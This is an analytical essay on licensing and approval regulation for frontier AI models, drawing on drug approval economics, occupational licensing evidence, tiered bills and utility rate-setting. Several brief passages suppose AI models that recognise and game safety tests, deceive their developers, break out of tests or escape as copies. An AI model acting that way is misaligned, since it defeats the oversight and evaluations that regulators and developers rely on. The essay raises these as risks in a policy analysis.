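Early evidence reduces uncertainty much more than late evidence does. If s and σ² are both 1 and t is in months, uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.5 after one month, to 0.25 after three and to 0.1 after nine.

When the agency approves a product, it gains political support from people who want the product but loses reputation in proportion to the danger. A later recall does not restore that reputation, so the agency treats approval as irreversible. It therefore keeps waiting even when the expected gain from approval slightly exceeds the expected loss, and approves only once the estimated danger is low enough for the net gain to outweigh the value of learning more. The net gain it requires shrinks as its uncertainty falls. The agency approves almost nothing immediately, and some products wait forever without a formal refusal.

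A firm that has applied many times before has an advantage in this model, because the agency starts out knowing more about it. Its products get through faster, sometimes even when its safety record is a little worse than average. Carpenter concludes that an incumbent's advantage does not prove capture. With AI, OpenAI's tenth model would probably get a quicker answer than a new company's first, even if the officials were neutral. Carpenter and Ezell also point out a benefit of frequent applications, which is that a drug company has a strong reason to behave well in front of a regulator whose approval it will need again. AI developers would have the same reason, since they would be applying again within months.

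Carpenter and Ting also model the firm's decision. The firm begins with a better estimate of the product's quality than the regulator has. It can apply, run another experiment, or give up, and both sides see the result of each experiment. If the product has quality x, approval is worth x to the firm but only x − k to the regulator, where k is the regulator's extra caution. Firms test more than they otherwise would, because a mediocre product they are willing to sell has no chance of approval without further testing. Firms with the best private information and early results apply first, while others experiment more or drop out. The regulator can deter the worst products, but it has trouble screening out those just below its standard.

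The assumption that both sides see every experiment is important because a developer could otherwise repeat a test and show the regulator only the best result. In the invented industry, a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing a single test, but a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts if results vary at random between runs. Showing only the best of five results would raise the chance that a model reported as passing is dangerous from 1.2 to 3.4 percent. Registering each test before it starts would prevent this.

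*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani 2019) models a firm that pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The firm keeps testing as long as approval seems likely enough to justify the cost. The regulator gets the information for free, so if it can always ask for more, it demands stronger evidence than it needs to break even. In the example with $20 billion of harm, the regulator breaks even at a 95.2 percent chance that the model is safe, but it might hold out for 99 percent. This high standard makes the firm give up too early on products that further testing might have shown to be good. If the regulator can commit to a standard before research starts, it should choose one somewhat lower than it would otherwise demand, which leaves both sides better off.

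Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society can be better off if the firm decides when to stop testing and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it application. This result is less persuasive for frontier AI, because another round of tests on a finished model usually costs much less than a clinical trial. The case for announcing the pass mark in advance does seem to apply to AI, though the regulator would have to keep the test questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

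### The record with medicines

American drug law has tried both a strict deadline and no deadline. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts that the FDA then had 60 days to reject an application. The FDA could extend the period to 180 days, but if it did not reject the application in time, the company could start selling the drug. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market largely by finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. In 1962 Congress removed the time limit and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

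In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman tried to measure what the 1962 amendments cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared under the old law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948–62 on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The equation predicted 41 a year for the period after 1962, so Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole decline. The benefits that patients lost on good drugs greatly exceeded what they saved on useless ones, and the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, puts the loss at $300–400 million a year.

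McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged the study in a comment also titled *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Peltzman's equation is weak support for such a strong conclusion, because it uses only 15 yearly observations and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed.

A comparison with Britain gives better evidence that the amendments had a large effect. Using data from Wardell, whose work helped start the debate over the American "drug lag", Peltzman calculated that the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for each British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. If the earlier ratio had held, the United States would have introduced slightly more than twice as many drugs in 1966–71 as it did. Peltzman's equation implies nearly three times as many for the same years.

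The estimate of the net loss is much less certain than the decline in new drugs. It largely assumes that doctors and patients learn from experience which drugs work, although Peltzman got a similar answer from expert ratings. It also leaves out any gain in safety, which Peltzman treated in a separate study. Since safety is the main reason for licensing AI, the 5 to 10 percent figure is little help in judging whether an AI licence would be worthwhile. The drop in new drugs is still a serious warning that approval can reduce the supply of new products.

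In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews and hire more staff, in exchange for deadlines. The goal for a standard review was 12 months until Congress shortened it to 10 in 1997, and the goal for a priority review stayed at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). No law forces the FDA to meet the deadlines. But the renewal of the fees depends on its performance, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and in 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

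The deadlines may have led to more errors in approval. In 2008 Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan Zucker examined 313 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved within two months of the deadline, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216. These percentages amount to about 14 and 7 drugs, so reclassifying two or three would change the ratio noticeably.

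Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times as likely to leave the market over safety concerns as those approved in the months after it. This is fairly good evidence that reviewers hurried, because difficult drugs, which take longer to review, should be at least as common among those that missed the deadline. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal that published the study, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main finding. According to Psychiatric Times, they recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines.

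### Sixty days for a new model

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would revive something like the 1938 rule. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but MeriTalk reports that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. In June, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) had criticised Trump's voluntary arrangement for lacking "real teeth".

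A 30-day review period restricts testing less for AI than it would for a drug. Liver damage may take months to appear in a patient, but testers can run a thousand copies of an AI model at once. In Carpenter's model, this means the agency gets more evidence per day. A month is probably enough for automated tests of hacking ability. Studies of whether an AI model helps beginners with laboratory work need human volunteers, and 60 days would barely be enough. Neither period is long enough to show how an AI model behaves after months of working alongside other AI agents.

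Testing more copies also reduces only random error. Carpenter's agency always learns the true danger if it waits long enough, because its trials measure that danger. If an AI model recognises the test, or the test omits the skill that matters, every copy will give the same wrong result, and testing more of them will not correct it.

One remedy, which *Certified Safe* borrows from the approval of new aircraft designs, is for the regulator and the developer to agree during training on which requirements the model must meet and which experiments would prove that it does. The final review would then consist mainly of running those experiments and checking the results. An unexpected ability could still disrupt the plan, but the reviewers would not spend their first two weeks deciding what to test.

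Delay affects developers and users differently. If a model stays its developer's best product for six months, a 60-day review would take up a third of that time. A drug with 12 years of patent protection left would lose only 1.4 percent of it to the same delay. Users lose less than this comparison suggests because they still have the previous model. If the new one is worth an extra $500 million a month to them, a two-month delay loses them $1 billion. Once every model goes through the same review, users remain about two months behind, and the gap doesn't grow unless the review also slows work on the next model. Developers could shorten the delay by letting the NSA begin its review while they finish their own tests.

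If a safety fix counted as a substantial modification, the faulty version could stay in use for up to two months while the NSA reviewed the fix. An approval law therefore needs an exception for urgent repairs, perhaps with the review afterwards.

The automatic release is the riskiest part of the bill. In the hypothetical industry, a model that the agency has not tested has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, more than four times the chance for a model that passed. Releasing it is better than refusing it only if a wrong approval does less than 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Even that threshold is too high, because the agency could extend the review instead, and an extra month of review delays the model's benefits by only a month, while a wrong refusal loses all of them. Developers would also have little reason to make an overdue review easier, and several might submit models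 at once. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, so a queue at the NSA would be hard to shorten.

Automatic release could sometimes make reviewers stricter. An NSA official with unanswered questions on the 59th day could recommend severe restrictions to avoid losing control of the model, much as Kelsey kept sending the thalidomide application back. The effect would depend largely on whether the clock starts when a developer first submits a model or only once the agency has everything it needs from the developer.

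When the agency is late with a decision, it makes sense to let a small update go ahead, but the first model with a new level of dangerous ability should probably have to wait for approval. Congress could still protect developers from waiting indefinitely by letting them ask a judge to order a decision. This might also satisfy the courts' demand for prompt answers when a licence restricts speech.

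### Approval that the regulator can withdraw

Carpenter's agency cannot undo a bad approval, but a regulator that can switch a model off has more freedom. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies products that the regulator can withdraw after release. Testing before release continues until the evidence is either bad enough to abandon the product or good enough to introduce it. Learning then continues on the market, possibly at a different speed, until bad news justifies withdrawal. When a good product would bring large benefits to people other than the firm, the regulator should set more lenient standards for approval and withdrawal than it would if it controlled the testing itself, because strict standards discourage firms from testing at all. Applying this to Covid-19 vaccines, Henry and colleagues favour earlier approval and a quick move to learning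 from actual use.

Withdrawal could change the decision in the invented industry too. If the $100 billion of harm from a dangerous model accumulates evenly over a year, and monitoring catches the problem after one month, the harm falls to about $8 billion. That is well below 85.5 times the $1 billion benefit, so the regulator can approve models that pass a single test, though it should still refuse those the test flags.

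The calculation fails when the harm comes all at once. Switching off a model does nothing about a pathogen that someone has already made with its help, or copies of the model that have already escaped. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Henry and colleagues contrast with the much slower approval of drugs, illustrates the problem. Regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019, only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

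Withdrawing approval can also be expensive when the model has caused no serious harm, since hospitals or banks may have rebuilt their systems around it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, examine activities that are costly to undo and whose effects on others become clearer only after they begin. They find that the regulator should sometimes promise not to reopen its decision. Such a promise would be reckless for a frontier model. A regulator could instead make withdrawal cheaper by requiring customers in critical services to keep a working substitute.

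Staged release limits the damage while evidence comes in. The developer might release a model to 10,000 customers, then to a million, and then to everyone, with a check at each step. This is a good way to find common faults but a poor way to find rare misuse. If one user in a million would try to build a weapon, the first group has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, while a release to 100 million people would include about 100 of them. The regulator should therefore give little weight to results from the first group when assessing that danger. The early stages are still useful if the developer gives early access to people who can fix weaknesses before attackers get the model.

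All of this depends on the developer and the regulator continuing to monitor the system after release. The experience with medicines is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA often requires a company to do further studies after approval, but Henry and colleagues describe surveillance of marketed drugs as difficult, which keeps the agency from ordering withdrawals in time. A company already selling its product also gains little from finishing a study that might end the sales. An AI regulator could avoid this by making early approvals expire after, say, 90 days unless the developer has delivered the results it promised.

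## What licensing does to entry and competition

Licensing weighs more heavily on small developers than on large ones, even if the regulator is honest and competent, because much of the cost of tests, applications and follow-up studies is the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose that holding a licence costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million. If both would otherwise keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the large developer's yearly profit would fall from $10 billion to $9.98 billion, while the small one would go from earning $10 million a year to losing $10 million. The small developer would need twice the revenue to break even.

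How badly it thins out a market depends on what firms already have to spend to get in. In a standard textbook model, customers spend a fixed total S each year, and N identical firms each decide how much to supply. Each firm earns S/N² before paying its yearly fixed cost F. Firms keep entering until one more would lose money, so the market holds about

N = √(S/F)

firms, rounded down, and the price is N/(N − 1) times the running cost.

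The same licence could halve the number of suppliers of an ordinary AI application and make almost no difference at the frontier. Suppose a market for AI legal assistants has sales of $1 billion a year and supports ten firms, each with fixed costs of $9 million. If a licence adds $20 million in compliance costs per firm, the market supports only five, and the price rises from 11 percent above running cost to 25 percent above. A frontier market with sales of $100 billion, where each developer spends $3 billion a year on training, supports five firms with or without the extra $20 million.

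Waiting is also harder on newcomers. A startup with $30 million in the bank and expenses of $5 million a month uses up a third of its money during a 60-day review, while an established developer goes on selling its previous model.

The chance of refusal can also deter investment. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and has a 60 percent chance of producing a model worth $1 billion. The expected value is $600 million, so investors should fund it. If the regulator would refuse one such model in five, the expected value falls to $480 million and they shouldn't. The regulator never learns of this project because nobody applies. An established developer can recover some of the loss from a refusal by using the model for its own work, if the law allows, or by having its existing staff repair it. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, applicants with a long record also get quicker answers.

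Lawmakers often give incumbents a further advantage by applying looser rules to existing products. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, gave general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, while later models had to comply from the start. Some transition period is hard to avoid, since the alternative is to switch off products that people use. But a permanent exemption would let incumbents use revenue from old models to pay for licensing new ones.

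### Evidence from occupations and hospitals

The largest body of evidence on licensing and entry concerns individual workers, such as barbers, electricians and nurses. Kleiner and Krueger surveyed American workers for *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013) and found that 29 percent needed a government licence. Licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar unlicensed workers, though some of that gap may reflect skill that the survey didn't measure.

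*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages by about 15 percent and cut employment by about 29 percent. It also made customers willing to pay more, presumably because they expected better work, which offset about 80 percent of the price increase. Workers and customers together still lost about 12 percent of the value they had been getting from the occupation. The estimate covers only occupations on which states disagree, where the case for licensing is probably weakest, so it provides little evidence about occupations that every state licenses, such as surgery.

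The studies differ most on quality. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) examined a website where people hire tradesmen for jobs at home. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. Customers mostly paid attention to reviews and prices. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and colleagues, 2020) studied American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 percent.

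I suspect the difference has to do with whether customers can judge the work. A homeowner knows whether the tap still drips and can write a review. A woman giving birth in 1910 could not judge her midwife's hygiene, and a mistake could kill her. Catastrophic risks from AI are more like the midwife's case, and most of the potential victims aren't customers.

Hospital regulation offers evidence on how licensing affects firms. Certificate-of-need laws require a hospital to show that its area needs a new facility before building one. Congress began pushing states to adopt these laws in 1974 and stopped in the 1980s, after which some states repealed theirs. Conover and Sloan (1998), in *Does Removing Certificate-of-Need Regulations Lead to a Surge in Health Care Spending?*, compared states over time. Long-established laws reduced the number of beds by about 2 percent but were associated with higher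 costs per admission and higher hospital profits. Spending did not surge after repeal.

Defenders of certificate-of-need laws argue that fewer, busier hospitals get more practice. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) found results consistent with this for heart bypass operations on older Americans. In states with a continuous certificate requirement, the average hospital did 84 percent more of these operations, and 4.4 percent of patients died, compared with 5.1 percent in states without one. But those states differ in many other ways. *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad, 2010) provides better evidence because it follows a single state, Pennsylvania, after it dropped its law in 1996. New heart surgery programmes opened and drew patients towards better surgeons, and this gain roughly equalled the cost of the additional programmes. These results give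 little support to the idea that keeping competitors out makes the remaining firms safer.

Software has no long record of licensing, but the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018, put a compliance burden on nearly everyone who handles personal data. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many apps earn very little, so even a modest fixed cost could drive them out of the market. The timing suggests the law contributed, but the study has no comparison group of unaffected apps, so other causes are hard to rule out.

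In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising and measurement tools. Shortly after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers and concentration in that market rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, so the early figures overstate the lasting effect. The exception was advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

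### Kapoor and Narayanan's objection

Soon after Altman's testimony, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that an AI licence would be impossible to enforce and would concentrate the market. Criminals can ignore the requirement. A government could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computation, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so the surveillance would have to cover ever smaller projects in every country.

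Their evidence on cost comes partly from image recognition, where training a program to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $23 million in seven years. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best language models anyone could download, had cost less than $1 million to train, on 384 chips over two months. They concluded that a licence might gain a few years at most.

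Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that if everyone relied on a handful of licensed models, one security flaw would affect thousands of products. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere, because all the employers would use the same model. A few companies would also have a great deal of influence over what people can say to a chatbot and what opinions they hear back. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have many universities, companies and charities build and test advanced models.

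The claims that licences cannot be enforced and that they keep out new firms seem to conflict. Both can be true if licensing stops law-abiding startups but not criminals or foreign laboratories, which would be about the worst possible result.

The argument about cost holds for older models but is much weaker for the newest. The cost of a given ability falls over time, but the cost of training a leading model keeps rising, so few organisations can afford to be at the frontier at any one time. A delay of a few years before more organisations can afford the same ability also helps a lot with some dangers. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, for example, the delay gives people time to fix them.

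Frontier AI development is already concentrated. The United States has five to ten frontier developers, each spending billions, so a licence required only for frontier models would probably not be what keeps the next one out. Having so few firms also makes supervision easier, because a regulator can station staff inside each one. But if only two firms serve the whole country, a regulator will hesitate to suspend either, because doing so would cut off half the supply.

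### Sparing small developers

The usual answer to the fixed-cost problem is to vary duties by firm size. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, defended the bill by arguing that developers should not all face the same regulation (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would license auditors, not developers, but a developer licence could use similar tiers.

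| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

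The amounts cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates, so a company can't avoid a higher tier by splitting itself up. The smallest firm in the large tier spends $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year. If the tier's duties cost $20 million a year, they would add 6 percent to that firm's development budget. This is a burden, but much smaller than the 40 percent in the earlier example. For the smallest firm in the top tier, the same cost would add 0.6 percent.

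A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending test to move to a higher tier. A laboratory that spends $20 billion and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no compulsory audit, however dangerous its models were. The tests are a reasonable measure of ability to pay, but they poorly measure a developer's capacity to do harm. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the House, also lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small firms from a regulator that wants to expand its authority, but it also prevents the regulator from lowering the thresholds to cover a small firm that turns out to be dangerous.

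The lowest tier may also be harsher than it looks. The bill counts the computation used in the original training run as well as any fine-tuning a developer applies to an existing model. On one reading, a startup that adapts a very large downloadable model immediately becomes a frontier developer, even though someone else did almost all the training. If it then broke the reporting rules, the bill's daily fines could put it out of business within weeks. The regulator would have to write rules on which modifications count as substantial, and a sensible rule could solve this problem.

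Other proposals would cover different sets of companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would apply only if a system's training used over $100 million in computing, in addition to its $500 million revenue test. Jayapal's charter framework has no lower limit, so even a small company would need an independent chief safety officer and board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. It would also help pay for the new authority through charter fees. If the framework became law in that form, its effect would be close to the example of the $50 million company.

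Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act could reduce the benefit of being in the lowest tier. The July version would have overridden state audit rules, freeing developers in that tier from compulsory frontier-safety audits nationwide. Under the revision, a state could require an audit of a developer that Congress had exempted. The summary of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office lists only three closely related state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the industry group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that total exaggerates the problem here. The dollar thresholds could still change, since the revision exists only as a summary.

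### Competitors outside the licence

A licensed developer will compete with some unlicensed rivals, including foreign companies and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights).

A Brookings commentary on licensing by a former FCC chairman compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. During his time at the agency, it shut down a station run from a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of enforcing AI licences. The FCC can trace a pirate station's broadcast with direction-finding equipment, but a model on a private computer emits no comparable signal. Serving a model to millions of people, however, takes a data centre, which inspectors can find.

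Whether such leakage cancels the benefit of a licence depends on how many people switch and on who they are. Suppose that the licence halves the harm per customer, and that an unlicensed model does three times as much harm as a licensed one did before the law. If a share x of customers switches, total harm falls only when

0.5(1 − x) + 3x < 1,

which means that x must be below one fifth. For ordinary faults such as bad medical advice, this seems a fair way to think about it, and most customers probably wouldn't move. For deliberate misuse it is far too optimistic. The people whom the safeguards stop are the ones with the strongest reason to switch, and one of them may be enough.

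Licensing delays such people by roughly the time by which the best unlicensed model trails the best licensed one. If that gap is six months, software companies can use the time to find and fix the flaws that the new model can exploit. The same delay helps much less against a pathogen, because the human immune system can't be updated the way software can.

Leakage to unlicensed models is good for competition. A licensed developer that raises its prices will lose customers to a free model that is nearly as capable, so the rent from its licence stays small. But the developer also pays compliance costs that its unlicensed rivals avoid, and if customers care little about the difference in safety, the more careful firm loses market share.

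A government can try to close the gap by excluding outsiders. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that two House committee chairmen have been investigating since April whether such models in American products endanger critical infrastructure. Neither step would stop a private person from downloading a model. A ban that covered ordinary businesses would make the licence more effective, but it would also remove the competitor that keeps licence holders' prices down.

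American developers who want to publish weights are in a harder position than foreign ones. Under the July FRONTIER Act, releasing weights can count as a substantial modification, which would require a new transparency report. A licensing regulator could refuse permission to publish. If it did, and foreign laboratories kept publishing models of the same quality, the United States would lose a competitor but still face most of the danger. Refusal makes much more sense when the model is well ahead of anything others have published.

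### Rules that lower safety

Licensing the wrong firm can make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both. The firms agree on how to share the revenue, the generalist brings the technology to safety level s₀, and the specialist raises it to s₁. In the simplest version, customers pay r for each unit of final safety, the generalist gets a share d of the revenue, and costs rise with the square of the effort. The two profits are

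generalist: d·r·s₁ − c₀s₀²

specialist: (1 − d)·r·s₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)²,

where c₀ and c₁ say how expensive safety is for each firm.

Let r be 4, both costs be 1, and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the generalist chooses a safety level of 1 and the specialist adds another 1, bringing the product to 2. Each firm earns 3.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 1.8 from the specialist alone. The product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8, even though it was already above the standard. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 regardless, so it spends nothing on safety and earns 3.6. The specialist does all the safety work and earns 0.36. With these numbers and a fixed split, any standard between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety, one below 1.5 has no effect, and one slightly above 2 raises safety.

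The specialist's profit also affects entry. A company that earns 0.36 instead of 3 has little left to cover the fixed cost of a licence, and many specialists are small firms.

Minimum standards for both firms can do better than no regulation. If the generalist must reach 1.2 and the specialist 1.8, and the generalist's share rises to 52 percent, the product reaches about 2.16 and the firms earn about 3.05 and 3.23, both more than before. They gain because each firm's safety work also brings in revenue for the other, which neither considers when deciding alone. The standard commits the generalist to doing more.

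Laufer and colleagues find that backfiring is common in their model, provided that without the rule the generalist would have spent something on safety and the specialist would have made a profit. The model simplifies by assuming that customers pay for safety, that the regulator can measure it and enforce the minimum perfectly, and that either firm can do the other's safety work. The last assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives poor medical advice, because the company that adapts it can add checks. It fails for an AI model that deceives its developer or breaks out of a test, which a specialist may be unable to fix. In that case, a rule for specialists alone would drive them out of business or lead them to certify something they cannot know to be true.

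## How a regulator would set the price of AI services

When licensing or the cost of training leaves customers with only a few suppliers, a government may want to control what those suppliers charge. American states regulate electricity prices mainly by cost of service. A public commission works out what it should cost to provide the service, then sets prices that bring in that amount. The basic formula is

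required revenue = operating cost + depreciation + allowed return × rate base.

The rate base is roughly what the company has invested and not yet recovered from customers through depreciation, which spreads the purchase price of equipment over its working life. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a guide from the association of American utility commissioners, lists taxes separately, but here operating cost includes them. The commission authorises a return but doesn't guarantee it, so a company that sells less than expected or wastes money earns less.

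### A rate case from filing to review

A company usually starts the process by asking for higher prices. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018), a handbook on American practice, describes a typical schedule. The company gives two months' notice, then files its proposed prices with supporting evidence. Commission staff, a public advocate for consumers and other interested groups have three months to demand documents, and then file their own evidence. The experts face cross-examination in the sixth month, and the commission decides after about nine months. Many cases settle earlier, which saves time but can leave the commission unsure what each side traded away.

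The audit of operating costs covers one "test year", either recent or forecast. Commissions let a company recover ordinary expenses dollar for dollar, but most disallow lobbying, charitable donations and advertising meant to improve its image. An AI provider's operating costs would include electricity, salaries and payments for data. Last year's accounts are a good guide when costs are stable. But if costs fell as fast as OpenAI's did after GPT-4, they would drop by about two thirds during a nine-month case. The commission would then have to rely on a forecast, and a company that overstated its future costs would collect the difference.

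Next, the commission values the rate base. It starts from what the company originally paid for its equipment, subtracts past depreciation, and makes smaller adjustments for items such as the cash the company needs to pay its bills. An investment normally has to be both prudent, meaning the decision was reasonable given what managers knew at the time, and used and useful, meaning it actually serves customers and the service would be worse or more expensive without it. A data centre left empty because demand never arrived could pass the first test and fail the second. The company formally has to prove both, but commissions often presume that an investment was prudent until someone produces evidence against it, which few people outside an AI company could do for a training run.

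The allowed return is an average of what the company pays its different investors. In the handbook's example, shareholders provide 45 percent of the money and get 10 percent a year, long-term lenders provide another 45 percent at 7 percent interest, and two smaller sources bring the average to 8.3 percent. The interest is on record, but the return shareholders require is an estimate, and each side hires experts to argue about it. In the years before 2018, most commissions settled on 9 to 11 percent for shareholders.

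American law gives commissions wide freedom in how they set rates. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Comm'n v. Hope Gas Co.* (1944), about a natural gas company in West Virginia. The federal commission valued the company's property at $33.7 million, based on what the company had paid for it, and allowed a return of 6.5 percent, or $2.2 million a year. The company wanted at least 8 percent on $66 million, based on the cost of building everything again, or $5.3 million a year. The statute required only that rates be "just and reasonable". The Court upheld the commission's order, holding that rates should be judged by their result rather than by the method used to set them. It said investors should earn about what they could get from businesses of similar risk, and enough for the company to keep its credit and raise new capital.

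An AI company would therefore have trouble overturning a rate order by attacking the formula, and would have to show that the total was too low. It might have a good case for a high return, since a frontier developer is a much riskier investment than a gas pipeline. But in an earlier case, *Bluefield* (1923), the Court had said that a utility isn't entitled to the profits people expect from speculative ventures. The two rulings are consistent for an electric company, which is a safe investment because its customers can't go elsewhere, but they are harder to reconcile for an AI company whose prices are regulated like a utility's and whose customers can still leave.

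After fixing the total, the commission divides it among groups of customers. Households make up about 90 percent of a typical American electric utility's customers, but only 50 percent of its peak demand and 40 percent of the energy it sells. If individual users had the same shares of an AI provider's accounts, peak demand and tokens, they could owe from 40 to 90 percent of a shared cost, depending on which measure the commission used. Free users make this harder, because somebody else has to pay for them. If the company's researchers also use the same chips to develop the next model, the commission would have to decide how much of that cost today's customers should pay.

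The new prices usually stay in force until the next case, apart from automatic adjustments for items such as fuel. Most utilities file again within two to five years, though some have gone more than ten. Commissions can start a review themselves but rarely do. A company whose costs are falling has no reason to ask for one, and it keeps the savings until the next case. Price caps deliberately let companies keep such savings between reviews.

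### How long a chip lasts

Imagine an AI provider that buys $20 billion of new equipment, spends $3 billion a year on operations and sells 4.4 quadrillion tokens a year. The commission allows a return of 9 percent and expects the equipment to last five years, so depreciation is $4 billion a year. In the first year, required revenue is

$3 billion + $4 billion + 0.09 × $20 billion = $8.8 billion,

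or $2 per million tokens. If the commission expects the equipment to last only three years, depreciation rises to $6.67 billion, required revenue to about $11.5 billion, and the price to $2.61. The customers get exactly the same service. To raise the price that much through the allowed return, the commission would have to increase it from 9 percent to more than 22 percent, so the argument about equipment life could easily matter more than the one about profit.

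Customers pay a return only on the part of the investment they haven't yet repaid, so the price falls over time if the commission updates it every year. Here is the price per million tokens if the equipment works for five years and nothing else changes:

| Year | Commission assumes five years | Commission assumes three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.61 |
| 2 | $1.92 | $2.47 |
| 3 | $1.84 | $2.33 |
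| 4 | $1.75 | $0.68 |
| 5 | $1.67 | $0.68 |

If 9 percent is also the return investors require, they do equally well in both columns, because faster repayment exactly offsets earning a return on a smaller balance. The assumption mostly determines whether early or late customers pay.

That changes if better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, when the company still has $8 billion to recover under the five-year assumption. Suppose it replaces everything for another $20 billion. If customers have to pay for both the old and the new equipment, the price in the fourth year jumps to $3.07. If the commission decides that the old equipment is no longer used and useful, investors lose the $8 billion. And if a rival with only new equipment can sell at $2, the company can't collect $3.07 even if the commission allows it. An electric utility avoids this problem because nobody else may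 sell in its territory. An AI regulator that wanted to guarantee recovery would have to keep out competitors, even though their lower prices would help customers.

How long AI equipment lasts is unsettled. Steel mills and railways spread their costs over 40 to 45 years, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use roughly five or six for AI hardware, according to Fortune (2026). The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic, the National Law Review reports. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) cites Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

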